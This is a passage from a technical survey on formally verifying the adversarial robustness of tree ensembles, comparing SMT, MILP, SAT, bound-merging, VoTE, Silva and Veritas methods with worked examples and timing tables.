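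VeriGB, the tool built on this encoding, passes the formula to Z3, an SMT solver, after removing every leaf that no input in the neighbourhood can reach. For models with several classes, it runs one search for each rival class in parallel and stops them all once one finds a counterexample. It can also check models that predict a number. For house prices, Einziger and colleagues checked whether changing six floor-area features by up to 160 square feet could move the predicted price by more than $100,000. With a limit of ten minutes per house, no check timed out on models with fewer than 500 trees, but 16% did with 500.

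Handwritten digits were harder. The table shows results for 200 MNIST training images when each pixel may change by one brightness step out of 255:

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 87.9% | 16.5% | 83.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
| 8 | 100 | 97% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
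| 10 | 20 | 95.6% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

A formula that lists every path through a tree writes each test once for every leaf below it. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, use a more compact formula in which, at each node, either the test holds and the left branch applies, or the test fails and the right branch applies. For a full tree of depth 10, this cuts the number of written tests from 10,240 to 2,046.

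Solver-based methods are designed mainly for flexibility. A user can add any condition that the SMT language can express, including relations between features, or include two copies of the ensemble to compare two inputs. In one experiment on MNIST with 50 boosted trees, each pixel could change by less than 75 steps and all pixels together by less than 3,000, which combines an L∞ limit with an L1 limit. The model also had to give the wrong digit a probability of at least 99%. The solver answered all 2,250 questions, taking 10 to 45 seconds for each. Removing unreachable leaves contributed most to this result. On similar MNIST questions, it eliminated about 80% of some 5,000 leaves.

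When Z3 runs out of time, Devos and colleagues split the input space in two at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable, then run Z3 again on each half. A counterexample in either half disproves robustness, so proving it requires showing that neither half contains one.

### The reason behind a proof

A counterexample shows how the prediction can change, but a verdict of "robust" alone gives the user nothing to inspect. Nie, Shi and Huang (2020), in *VARF*, address this for random forests with a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of conditions that cannot all hold at once but can if any one is removed. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *MUC-driven Feature Importance Measurement and Adversarial Analysis for Random Forest*, give the example of x > 1, y < 0, y > x and y > −3. The first three conditions form a core because they cannot all hold, though any two can, and the fourth is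 not needed for the contradiction.

The proof for the credit model at ε = 0.3 uses four limits on the input, since x1 and x2 must each be at least 4.7 and at most 5.3. If x1 could rise freely, it would reach the refusing strip, and if x2 could fall freely, tree B would switch to −2. Lowering x1 or raising x2 never changes the decision, so the core contains only the upper limit on x1 and the lower limit on x2. This is useful to an applicant, or to a developer who suspects measurement error in one feature. *VARF* also scores features by how much they contribute to robustness around a sample.

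A formula can have several cores, and the solver returns only one, so a feature missing from it may still appear in another. Ma and colleagues also use cores to look for counterexamples. They start with a neighbourhood of zero width, widen it only along the features in the current core, and repeat until the solver finds a different prediction. Each round that finds no counterexample proves robustness within a box that may be wider along some features than others.

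### Counting votes with a SAT solver

A decision tree's output depends only on which side of each threshold the input values fall. In the doctoral thesis *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2022), Gisolfi uses this to avoid arithmetic. Gisolfi's tool, the Tree Ensemble Accreditor, encodes a voting forest as a purely logical formula and passes it to the SAT solver CaDiCaL.

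Each test becomes a true-or-false variable. The ordering rule is the same as in the MILP, so if "x1 is at most 5.4" is true, "x1 is at most 5.8" is also true. Other rules connect each test to the branches below it and each leaf to a vote. The neighbourhood fixes the value of any test that has the same answer throughout it. For p with ε = 0.5, x1 and x2 both range from 4.5 to 5.5, so "x1 is at most 5.8" is true, "x2 is at most 4.3" is false, and only "x1 is at most 5.4" can be either.

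The harder part is counting votes without numbers. The Accreditor introduces a variable for each statement of the form "at least j of the first m trees vote for this class". The statement is true if either at least j of the first m − 1 trees vote for the class, or at least j − 1 of them do and tree m does too. Suppose each tree in the credit model votes "approve" when its leaf is positive. At p, trees A and B approve, so "at least 2 of the first 2" is true, and so is "at least 2 of the first 3". If the test at 5.4 fails, tree A switches to "refuse" and only tree B still approves, so the majority changes and the solver has found a violation.

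The number of counting variables grows with the square of the number of trees. A forest of 25 trees needs 325 per class, but one of 1,000 trees would need about 500,000. The method also requires every vote to have equal weight, so it does not cover boosted models, whose leaf values are arbitrary numbers.

On 3,000 simulated vehicle encounters with six features, Gisolfi compared the Accreditor with VoTE, a tool that enumerates the regions in which an ensemble's output is constant. With 20 trees of depth 20, the Accreditor took 965 seconds and VoTE took 367. With 25 trees of the same depth, the Accreditor took 1,950 seconds and VoTE took 2,520. The VoTE times come from an earlier publication and from separately trained forests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the SAT method's running time grows more slowly as trees are added.

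On MNIST, VoTE could handle only changes within a sliding window of 5 × 5 pixels. The Accreditor checked changes of one brightness step in all 784 pixels at once, for 10,500 images. Solving took a total of 80 seconds for 20 trees of depth 5 and 39 hours (about 13 seconds per image) for 25 trees of depth 20. On radiation-scanner data with over 300 features, solving took less than 10 milliseconds per sample on average.

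The encodings differ in the models and questions they cover:

| Encoding | Ensembles | Distances | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILP, Kantchelian and colleagues | sums of leaf values, two classes | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | linear rules on the tests, such as one choice per category |
| SMT, Einziger and colleagues | boosted models for classes or numbers | L∞, and others that are linear, such as L1 | whole-number features |
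| SMT, Devos and colleagues | any sum of trees | L∞ and L1, alone or combined | relations between features, confidence, comparison of two inputs |
| SAT, Gisolfi | forests with equal votes | a separate limit for each feature | any combination of boxes |

Either an SMT or a MILP solver works for an ordinary L∞ check of a boosted model. The choice of solver matters more when a counterexample must also obey rules that hold for the data.

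### Current running times

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) report more recent timings in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*. They ran the MILP encoding in SCIP, an open-source solver, on a single processor core. They tested eight training methods on six datasets, including credit, fraud and malware data. For each dataset, they chose ε so that about 10% of the inputs an ordinary random forest classified correctly had a counterexample.

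Checking a whole test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. The test sets had at most about 2,000 inputs, and for a set of that size, 1,000 seconds is half a second per input. These datasets are easier to verify than image data with hundreds of features, but they are closer to how people use tree ensembles.

Within each dataset, the slowest training method took about 100 times as long to verify as the fastest. Boosted models were generally about ten times faster to verify than random forests. Gerlach and colleagues tuned the depth and number of trees separately for each method, so part of this gap may reflect model size. They suspect that how each method chooses its splits also matters, but they did not separate the two effects.

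In a separate experiment with random forests of 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9, solving time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both depth and number of trees. Using a tenth as many trees made verification 10 to more than 1,000 times faster. Two of the most effective robust training methods for forests produced models that took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. A developer who verifies every candidate model during tuning spends this extra time on each one.

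Some exact methods do not use general-purpose solvers. Matsunaga and Yoshimura (2024), in *Formal Verification and Summarization of Results for Tree Ensemble Models*, propose an exhaustive method that also summarises its results. Gerlach and colleagues list another 2024 method by the same two researchers among those that bound the input space directly, without an MILP or SMT solver. Tools designed for trees can be much faster than general-purpose solvers. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024) reports that Veritas, one such tool, far outperformed both Z3 and Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, at verifying tree ensembles that choose actions.

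### Answers and time-outs

Counterexamples should be checked by running the model on them, which is easy, because Zaro's exact solver sometimes returned inputs that the actual model did not misclassify. MILP solvers round numbers and tolerate tiny constraint violations, so a sum very close to zero can end up on the wrong side of zero.

A proof of robustness covers the whole neighbourhood, so running the model can't confirm it. The proof is valid only if the encoding matches the model and the solver works correctly. SAT solvers have an advantage because they can output the steps of a proof for a separate program to check. If a developer adds conditions on the input, the proof covers only the inputs that meet them, so it doesn't apply to any real cases they wrongly exclude.

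A time-out on a yes-or-no question proves nothing about the input. In the MNIST results of Einziger and colleagues, the solver found violations for 60.5% of the images with 20 trees of depth 10, and for 25% with 100 trees of the same depth. But 60% of the checks on the larger model timed out, so its true share of violations could be anywhere from 25% to 85%. Counting time-outs as violations would also be a mistake. For the model with 50 trees of depth 8, the solver proved 40% of the images robust at a radius of three brightness steps and 42.5% at five. Any image that is robust at five steps is also robust at three, so if the sample was the same, some of the images that timed out at three steps must have been robust.

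Hard cases can cluster near the threshold where the solver's answer changes from yes to no. Devos and colleagues searched an income model with 30 trees for two people who differ only in sex but receive opposite predictions, each with at least a given probability. Up to a probability of 0.8, the solver found such pairs easily. Above 0.85, it proved that there were none. Between these values, it did not finish within 20 minutes. Leaving time-outs out of the results can therefore remove the cases closest to the threshold.

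An unfinished search for r* is more informative, because any counterexample it has found gives an upper bound. For the hardened digit model that Gurobi could not solve in a day, Kantchelian and colleagues started the solver from the result of a fast attack and kept the best counterexample after an hour. Under L1, L2 and L∞, these counterexamples were much closer than the exact optimum for the ordinary model, which is solid evidence that hardening made the model more fragile under those distances. Under L0, they were further away than for any other model tested, but this is weaker evidence of an improvement because a longer search might have found closer ones.

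## Bounds from merged leaf boxes, and what a failed proof means

A verifier can prove an input robust without computing the exact worst value of the ensemble's sum. It only needs a bound that the sum cannot cross anywhere in the neighbourhood and that lies on the right side of zero. Chen and colleagues use this idea in their multi-level algorithm, which they released as treeVerification, a tool for models built with the boosted-tree library XGBoost. The algorithm is usually far faster than an exact solver, but if it stops before merging all the trees, it may fail to prove an input robust even when no violation exists.

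### Merging the trees in groups

Suppose the model refuses an input, so the verifier has to show that the sum stays negative throughout the neighbourhood. The algorithm takes five steps:

1. Discard every leaf whose box does not overlap the neighbourhood.
2. Divide the trees into small groups. Chen and colleagues mostly use two to four trees per group.
3. In each group, list the combinations of leaves that some input can reach, and add up the values in each combination.
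4. Take the highest total from each group and add these together. The result is an upper limit on the ensemble's sum. If it is negative, the input is robust.
5. Otherwise, treat each combination as a single leaf with its own box, join the groups into larger ones and return to step 3.

The limit is never too low, because every combination that an input can reach survives each round, and its total cannot exceed the sum of the groups' highest totals. The limit is too high when the combinations with those highest totals conflict, so that no single input reaches them all.

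The three-tree credit model shows this at the input q = (5.6, 3.5) with ε = 0.3. The model refuses q with a sum of −4. In the neighbourhood, x1 runs from 5.3 to 5.9 and x2 from 3.2 to 3.8. Tree B can only give −2, because x2 stays below its threshold of 4.3. Trees A and C can each give −1 or +2. Taking the highest value from each tree gives 2 − 2 + 2 = +2, so the verifier has not proved the refusal. Merging trees A and C gives:

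| Leaf of A | Leaf of C | Values of x1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | 5.3 to 5.4 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | above 5.4, up to 5.8 | −2 |
| −1 | +2 | above 5.8, up to 5.9 | +1 |
| +2 | +2 | none | impossible |

The highest total is now +1. Adding tree B's −2 lowers the limit to −1, which proves that the model refuses every input in the neighbourhood.

The limit depends on which trees are merged first. Merging trees A and B would have given a highest total of 2 − 2 = 0, and adding tree C's +2 would have left the limit at +2. The published algorithm groups trees in numerical order, so with the order A, B, C it would merge A and B first and need a second round to reach −1. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) criticises the method because nothing guides it towards the merges that would help, and found that most of its work does not improve the limit.

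Each round also takes much more computation than the last. Two trees with 8 leaves each have at most 64 combinations, four trees have at most 4,096 and eight trees have at most about 17 million. The actual numbers are lower because some leaves are discarded and some combinations are impossible. Even so, Devos and colleagues report that the algorithm stalls after a few rounds, while merging 200 trees completely, two groups at a time, would take eight rounds.

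Chen and colleagues also describe a way to lower the limit without further merging. They put the groups in a line and require each chosen combination to overlap the one chosen from the next group. The order A, C, B rules out the impossible pair and gives −1. The order A, B, C gives +2 again, because A and C are not adjacent. On the diabetes data, this refinement raised the average proved radius from 0.042 to 0.044 and took less time, since smaller groups were enough. On HIGGS, it raised the radius only from 0.0022 to 0.0023 and increased the time per input from 1.3 to 22 seconds.

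### From yes-or-no answers to a radius

To get a lower bound on r*, treeVerification runs the algorithm repeatedly in a binary search over the radius.

At q, the bound without merging proves robustness up to a radius of 0.2. Beyond that, the +2 leaves of trees A and C are both within reach and the bound jumps to +2. With A and C merged, the proof holds up to 0.8, where x2 reaches tree B's threshold. Just past that distance the model approves some inputs, such as (5.3, 4.31), so r* is 0.8 and the merged bound is exact. A binary search from 0 to 1 would succeed at 0.5 and 0.75, fail at 0.875 and 0.8125, and succeed at 0.78125. After ten steps, the number Chen and colleagues use, it would have proved a radius of 0.7998.

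With more than two classes, the algorithm compares the predicted class with each other class separately and keeps the smallest radius. For a digit model with 200 trees per class, it makes nine comparisons, each involving 400 trees.

### Results on nine datasets

Chen and colleagues compared their bound with the exact r* from the MILP method of Kantchelian and colleagues. They report results for nine datasets, although their abstract mentions ten. For each dataset, they tested one model with ordinary training and one with robust training, which chooses each split by how well it works when the training inputs move in the worst possible way. The percentages in the table are the average bound divided by the average r*. The times are seconds per input, first for the bound (including all ten steps of the search) and then for the exact solver.

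| Dataset | Trees (per class if more than two) | Ordinary: share of r* | Ordinary: seconds | Robust: share of r* | Robust: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 99% | 0.001 / 0.012 | 100% | 0.001 / 0.009 |
| diabetes | 20 | 86% | 0.018 / 0.061 | 97% | 0.006 / 0.034 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 87% | 0.101 / 4.64 | 89% | 0.58 / 2.52 |
| covtype | 80 | 79% | 3.39 / 355 | 70% | 4.84 / 305 |
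| webspam | 100 | 66% | 0.404 / 47.2 | 73% | 0.345 / 83.7 |
| MNIST | 200 | 100% | 5.14 / 367 | 96% | 12.6 / 615 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 200 | 86% | 11.8 / 1,150 | 78% | 18.0 / 2,460 |
| HIGGS | 300 | 79% | 1.29 / 4,080 | 75% | 1.41 / 3,540 |
| MNIST (2 or 6) | 1,000 | 81% | 0.585 / 23.0 | 98% | 3.68 / 91.5 |

The bound saves the most time where the exact solver is slowest. On HIGGS, computing the bound is about 3,000 times faster than running the exact solver, and the bound is still at least three quarters of r*. For the ordinary ijcnn1 model, the paper reports a speed-up of 4.6, but its running times give 46, so one of these figures must be a misprint.

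The percentages for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, covtype and HIGGS are less certain than the rest. The exact solver was so slow on these datasets that Chen and colleagues averaged r* over 50 inputs, but they averaged the bound over 500. Zhang and colleagues ran the exact solver on 50 images with the same ordinary MNIST model and got an average r* of 0.014, compared with 0.011 for Chen and colleagues. If r* is 0.014, the bound would be about 79% of r* instead of 100%.

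Dropping the whole-number requirement from the MILP also gives a lower bound on r*, but on all nine datasets this was slower and much looser than the merged bound. For the ordinary HIGGS model, the relaxed MILP took 50 minutes per input and proved an average radius of 0.00035, while the merged bound proved 0.0022 in about a second.

Robust training raised the proved radius on every dataset. On MNIST it went from 0.011 to 0.253 with no loss of accuracy, while on HIGGS it went from 0.0022 to 0.0063 and accuracy fell from 76% to 71%. A higher lower bound could mean that the model is more robust, or only that the bound is tighter for that model. The improvement is proved if the robust model's lower bound exceeds the distance at which an attack has found counterexamples for the ordinary model. With the attack that Chen and colleagues ran, this holds on average for five of the nine datasets. With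 the closer counterexamples that Zhang and colleagues found, it also holds for HIGGS and webspam. For covtype and ijcnn1 the robust model's lower bound falls slightly short of that distance, but the exact values of r* confirm the improvement.

The robust MNIST model has a verified accuracy of 78% at ε = 0.2 and an ordinary accuracy of 98%. The algorithm took 12.6 seconds per image, and the exact solver took about 10 minutes. To obtain the bounds on r*, Chen and colleagues merged the trees only twice, into groups of four, so the 400 trees in each comparison still formed 100 groups. The bounds come close to r* even with so little merging, which suggests that most of the conflicts that matter in this model occur between a few trees at a time.

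### Letting one feature take any value

The algorithm works for any box-shaped set of inputs, including boxes that are not centred on the test input. For example, a user can let one feature take any value and hold the others fixed, to try to prove that this feature alone cannot change the prediction.

In the credit model, changing either feature alone cannot reverse the refusal of q. With x2 fixed at 3.5, tree B gives −2 and trees A and C together give at most +1. With x1 fixed at 5.6, trees A and C each give −1 and tree B gives at most +1. The sum is at most −1 in both cases. However, the model approves (5.3, 4.4), which differs from q in both features. A feature that cannot change the decision alone may therefore still matter in combination with others.

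Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to single pixels in MNIST images and measured how far each could change before the proof failed. Many pixels could take any value. The ordinary model had a few pixels with very small proved ranges, and such pixels largely disappeared in the robust model. Unlike the usual importance scores for tree models, which depend only on the model, the proved ranges also depend on the image and come with a guarantee.

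### Other distances

*On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends the algorithm to L0, L1, L2 and similar distances. Neighbourhoods under these distances are not boxes, so pairwise overlap no longer guarantees that a merged box reaches the neighbourhood. Each time the algorithm merges boxes, it therefore measures the distance from the input to the merged box and discards the box if the distance exceeds ε. This check takes time proportional to the number of features.

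At q with an L1 radius of 0.9, for example, reaching the +2 leaf of tree A requires changing x1 by 0.2, and reaching the +1 leaf of tree B requires changing x2 by slightly more than 0.8. An attacker can make either change but not both, since together they add up to more than 1.0. The same is true of the +2 leaf of tree C. The extra check removes these combinations, which lowers the highest possible total from +2 to −1 and proves robustness.

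The check works only within a group. If A and C form one group and B another, each group's best combination may use the whole allowance of 0.9, so the limit is +2 again. Under L∞, two groups that change different features cannot conflict this way, because changing one feature does not reduce how far another can move.

Wang and colleagues tested the method under L1 on five models with 20 trees each, merging up to nine trees per group. On four of the models, the verified error (100% minus verified accuracy) matched the exact solver's. On the fifth, which distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s, it was 8.8%, compared with 8.6% for the exact solver. The method was two to eight times faster than the exact solver. These ensembles are small, and the exact solver took less than a tenth of a second per input, so the results are weak evidence about models with hundreds of trees.

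For ensembles of one-test trees, Wang and colleagues also give an exact method for L0. It calculates how far each feature alone can push the sum towards the other class, then adds the largest effects, up to the allowed number of features. When one feature could take any value, the verified error was 4.5% for a model that separates the digits 1 and 5, 96% on the breast-cancer data and 100% on the diabetes data. Because the method is exact, every correctly classified input that it failed to prove robust has a violation, which would not follow if the failed proof came from a bound that stopped early.

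### What "not proved" leaves open

At q, the limit before merging was +2. A user who stopped there and recorded a violation at ε = 0.3 would have been wrong, because the nearest approved input is 0.8 away. The limit showed only that the algorithm had not yet ruled out a violation. How to read each result of the algorithm depends on how far the merging went:

| Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|
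| Proof of robustness at radius ε | The input is robust, however few trees the algorithm merged |
| No proof, with several groups left | Nothing: the input may or may not be robust |
| No proof, with all trees merged into one group | The limit is the true worst value, so if it is past zero there is a violation |
| Radius from the binary search | A lower bound on r*, which matches r* to within the last step if every check merged all the trees |
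| Verified accuracy | A minimum for the share of inputs that are correctly classified and robust |

Complete merging can be practical with 20 trees. On the diabetes data, Chen and colleagues kept adding rounds and the bound converged to the exact r*. For the larger models in their main experiments, they stopped well before that point.

Early stopping affects a substantial share of cases. Devos and colleagues compared the merging algorithm with their own tool, Veritas, in 1,260 binary searches on MNIST, using a model with 50 trees per digit and a limit of 10 seconds per check. In 15.5% of the searches, Veritas proved robustness at a radius where merging had failed, and so ended with a larger lower bound. In each of those searches, merging had returned "not proved" for at least one neighbourhood that contained no violation.

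Confirming a violation requires a counterexample, and according to Devos and colleagues, the merging algorithm supplies one only if it runs to completion. An extra test that takes little computation is to check whether the groups' best combinations all overlap. If they do, some input reaches them all, and the bound is exact even though the merging is unfinished. For example, the model approves p = (5, 5), and with ε = 1 the values that push hardest towards refusal are −1, −2 and −1. Their boxes share the point (5.5, 4.2), which the model refuses, so this point confirms a violation without merging any trees.

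If the best combinations do not overlap, an attack may still find a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues ran their leaf-by-leaf search on the models of Chen and colleagues, starting from 20 random counterexamples for each input. The search took less than half a second per input on every dataset. Together, the two methods leave a range of radii with neither a proof nor a counterexample. The ranges below are approximate because the figures are averages and the two groups did not always use the same number of test inputs.

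| Model | Proved robust up to | Counterexample found at |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| MNIST, robust | 0.253 | 0.290 |
| webspam, ordinary | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| webspam, robust | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| HIGGS, ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.004 |
| HIGGS, robust | 0.0063 | 0.010 |

For the robust MNIST model, the range is narrow, and a check at a radius of 0.2 or 0.35 will usually give a definite answer. For the ordinary model, the counterexamples are more than 2.5 times as far away as the proved radius, so many checks at radii between 0.011 and 0.029 will be inconclusive.

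The distinction matters whenever someone uses the tool to count violations. Chandra and colleagues used treeVerification to find their 258 violations, and they do not say in the main text of their paper whether each came with a counterexample.

An exact solver can settle the remaining cases. For the robust MNIST model at ε = 0.2, up to 20% of the test images, or about 2,000 of 10,000, are correctly classified but not proved robust. At 10 minutes per image, the solver would need two weeks for these and ten weeks for the whole test set, so using the bound first avoids most of the solver's work.

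## Tools that split the neighbourhood or search it in order of promise

The merging algorithm keeps a single bound for the whole neighbourhood, so a few conflicting leaves can prevent a proof for all of it. VoTE and Silva split the neighbourhood into smaller boxes and decide each box separately. Veritas builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time, always extending the combination that could still shift the sum furthest towards a different prediction. Given enough time and memory, all three tools decide every case, and they can often return a counterexample long before covering the whole neighbourhood.

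### VoTE: cutting boxes until each is settled

*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) describes a first version of VoTE that lists every region in which the model's output is constant. VoTE goes through the trees in order, chooses one leaf from each, and keeps the box of inputs that reach all the leaves chosen so far. If the box becomes empty, VoTE drops the combination. Once it has a leaf from every tree, it can compute the exact output for the box and check whether the prediction has changed.

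At each split, VoTE explores the smaller box first, because it is more likely to become empty soon. On MNIST, this order was 3 to 12 times faster than always starting with the left branch or always starting with the right.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found the method practical for up to 25 trees of depth 20 on data with few features, such as the simulated vehicle encounters. On MNIST, listing the regions would have taken too long if all the pixels could change at once, so the early results cover only changes within a small sliding window.

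The second version adds a quick bound that often makes the full list unnecessary. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. Take a box of inputs, which at first is the whole neighbourhood.
2. For each tree, find the lowest and highest values the box can reach, and add them up over all trees. The resulting range contains every output the model can give in the box. With several classes, each class gets its own range.
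3. Return "pass" if the original class is the only possible prediction, "fail" if the original class is impossible throughout the box, and "unsure" otherwise.
4. If the answer is "unsure", choose a tree that has not been used yet, cut the box along the edges of that tree's leaf boxes, and repeat the steps for each piece.

The range may be too wide, because it can combine leaves that no single input reaches together. For an uncut box, it equals the bound the merging algorithm starts from. Each cut fixes the value of one more tree, so once all the trees are fixed, the output is exact and the result cannot be "unsure".

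In the three-tree credit model, the input p = (5, 5) has a sum of +2 and the model approves it. With ε = 1, both features run from 4 to 6. If VoTE uses the trees in the order A, B, C and takes the smaller piece first, it finds a violation in three rounds:

| Box | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole neighbourhood | −1 or +2 | −2 or +1 | −1 or +2 | −4 to +5 | unsure |
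| x1 above 5.4 | −1 | −2 or +1 | −1 or +2 | −4 to +2 | unsure |
| x1 above 5.4, x2 at most 4.3 | −1 | −2 | −1 or +2 | −4 to −1 | fail |

The model refuses every input in the last box, so any of them, such as (5.5, 4.2), is a counterexample. VoTE does not need to cut the box along tree C, because the sum is negative whichever leaf of C the input reaches.

A proof of robustness takes longer because every piece has to pass. The model refuses q = (5.6, 3.5), and with ε = 0.3 the first range is −4 to +2, so VoTE cannot yet decide. Splitting the neighbourhood along tree A gives one piece where x1 is at most 5.4 and the sum is exactly −1, and another where x1 is above 5.4 and the sum lies between −4 and −1. Both pieces pass, so the refusal is proved robust.

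The quick bound helped some models far more than others. These are the times in seconds for whole test sets, with MNIST changes still limited to the sliding window:

| Model | First version | With the quick bound |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle data, forest, 25 trees of depth 15 | 1,637 | 2 |
| MNIST, forest, 50 trees of depth 5 | 21,041 | 91 |
| MNIST, boosted, 75 trees of depth 10 | 689 | 183 |

The new version could also handle changes to all 784 pixels at once. Checking 10,500 images, with each pixel allowed to change by up to one brightness step, took about two hours for a forest with 50 trees of depth 10 and six and a half hours for a boosted model of the same size. Neither run finished with 75 trees of that depth. In one of the slower experiments, a single image took 34% of the total time.

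VoTE also copies the arithmetic of the library that trained the model. It uses 32-bit numbers and adds the outputs of a forest's trees, then divides by the number of trees. Another library might divide each tree's output first, and rounding could produce a slightly different score. When two classes are almost tied, a proof for one order of operations may not hold for the other.

*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) formally describes VoTE's algorithm and adds mechanisms to make the tool set more scalable. Once VoTE has split a box, it can check each piece independently, so the checks are easy to run in parallel across processor cores.

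### Silva: exact boxes

Silva uses a similar loop, but Ranzato and Zanella derive it from abstract interpretation, a technique for proving properties of computer programs. The technique runs a program on a description of a whole set of inputs rather than on one input at a time. The description must cover every input in the set for the result to be sound. It may also cover extra inputs, which can cause false alarms.

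For ordinary decision trees, boxes describe the sets of inputs exactly. A test on a single feature, such as "x1 is at most 5.4", cuts a box into two smaller boxes, so any number of these tests still gives boxes. A test that compares two features, such as "x1 − x2 is at most 1", would cut the box diagonally, and the smallest box around one of the pieces would also contain inputs from the other side of the cut. Ranzato and Zanella note that a tool could handle such tests exactly by using octagons instead, whose sides can also run diagonally.

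The boxes must also record whether each end is open or closed. At p with ε = 0.4, x1 runs from 4.6 to 5.4 inclusive. Tree A's −1 leaf covers only values above 5.4, so the neighbourhood does not reach it. A tool that treated every interval as closed would include this leaf at x1 = 5.4, calculate a sum of −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, and report a violation that does not exist. Because Silva represents both kinds of end correctly, Ranzato and Zanella could prove that its answer is always right for trees with single-feature tests, provided the run finishes.

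For each box, Silva computes a range of scores for every class and removes any class that cannot win. Suppose the ranges for four classes are 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4. The third class always scores at least 5, so the second and fourth can never win, and only the first and third remain. If the original class is the only one left, the box is safe. If the original class has been removed, the whole box consists of counterexamples. Otherwise, Silva cuts the box along the leaves of the next tree. It starts with the boxes that a heuristic rates as most likely to contain a counterexample. This can save a lot of time when there is a violation, but when there is none, Silva has to check all the boxes.

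Ranzato and Zanella write that VoTE does not return counterexamples, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani say that a "fail" from VoTE comes with the region that caused it. Silva returns the same kind of answer.

The two groups also disagree about speed. Ranzato and Zanella ran both tools on the 10,000 MNIST test images with a change of one brightness step per pixel, and measured the following times in seconds:

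| Model | Silva | VoTE |
|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 trees of depth 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Forest, 50 trees of depth 10 | 4,353 | 7,704 |
| Boosted, 75 trees of depth 10 | 6 | 116 |
| Boosted, 100 trees of depth 10 | 147 | 974 |

But each tool checked its own models, which were trained separately with the same settings. For one pair of forests, the share of images that were correctly classified and robust differed by 3.6 percentage points, whereas two exact tools checking the same forest would have to agree. On two larger models, VoTE exceeded the overall limit of seven hours, while Silva finished within two and a half hours. However, Silva had a limit of 60 seconds per image. A similar limit might have helped VoTE, since a few images can take up much of the running time.

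Memory can also limit what a tool can check. Silva needed 64 gigabytes for the ordinary MNIST forest of Calzavara and colleagues. This is probably because Silva keeps a list of all the boxes it still has to refine, while VoTE follows one series of cuts to its end before starting another.

The choice of model can matter much more than the choice of tool. For a boosted MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 10, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani reported a running time of 23,292 seconds and found 16% of the images robust. Ranzato and Zanella trained a model of the same size with nearly the same accuracy, and on it VoTE took 5 seconds and found 92.4% of the images robust. Both experiments used a radius of one brightness step. Ranzato and Zanella used CatBoost's default learning rate, which controls how strongly each new tree corrects the earlier ones. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani raised it to 0.5 in their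 first VoTE paper. If they did so again, the difference in learning rate may explain most of the gap.

Silva's running time also varies widely between inputs. For a boosted model with 25 trees of depth 7 on motor-sensor data with 48 features, Silva took 0.8 seconds per input on average, but almost 23 minutes on the slowest input.

### Veritas: following the most promising combination

Devos and colleagues treat verification as an optimisation problem in their tool, Veritas. If the model refuses an input, Veritas searches the neighbourhood for the highest sum, and if the model approves it, for the lowest. The input is robust if this extreme value is on the same side of zero as the input's own sum.

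Veritas chooses one leaf from each tree in turn and keeps only combinations whose boxes overlap. It gives every partial combination a score:

score = g + h

Here g is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. To compute h, Veritas adds up the most extreme value that each remaining tree can still reach from the current box. The score is optimistic. No completion of the combination can go beyond it, and it may be unreachable because the extreme leaves of different remaining trees can conflict.

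The search always extends the partial combination with the most extreme score. This is the A* algorithm, which route planners use to find shortest paths. When a complete combination has the most extreme score, no other combination can have a more extreme sum, so its sum is the exact worst case.

At p with ε = 1, the model approves, so Veritas looks for the lowest sum:

| Leaves chosen | g | h | Score |
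|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| A: +2 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| A: −1 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| A: −1, B: −2 | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| A: −1, B: +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A: −1, B: −2, C: −1 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| A: −1, B: −2, C: +2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Veritas extends tree A's −1 leaf first, because its score of −4 is lower than the +2 leaf's score of −1. It then adds tree B's −2 leaf and tree C's −1 leaf, which brings the sum to −4 and completes the combination. Every point in the combination's box, where x1 is above 5.4 and at most 5.8 and x2 is from 4 to 4.3, is a counterexample. Veritas never extends tree A's +2 leaf, because no combination containing it can have a sum below −1.

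For the refused input q with ε = 0.3, Veritas searches for the highest sum, starting with a score of 2 − 2 + 2 = +2. Adding tree A leaves two options, both with a score of −1. If A gives +2, x1 is at most 5.4, so tree C can only give −1. If A gives −1, tree C can still give +2, but the total is again −1. No input in the neighbourhood can have a positive sum, so Veritas can stop after one step.

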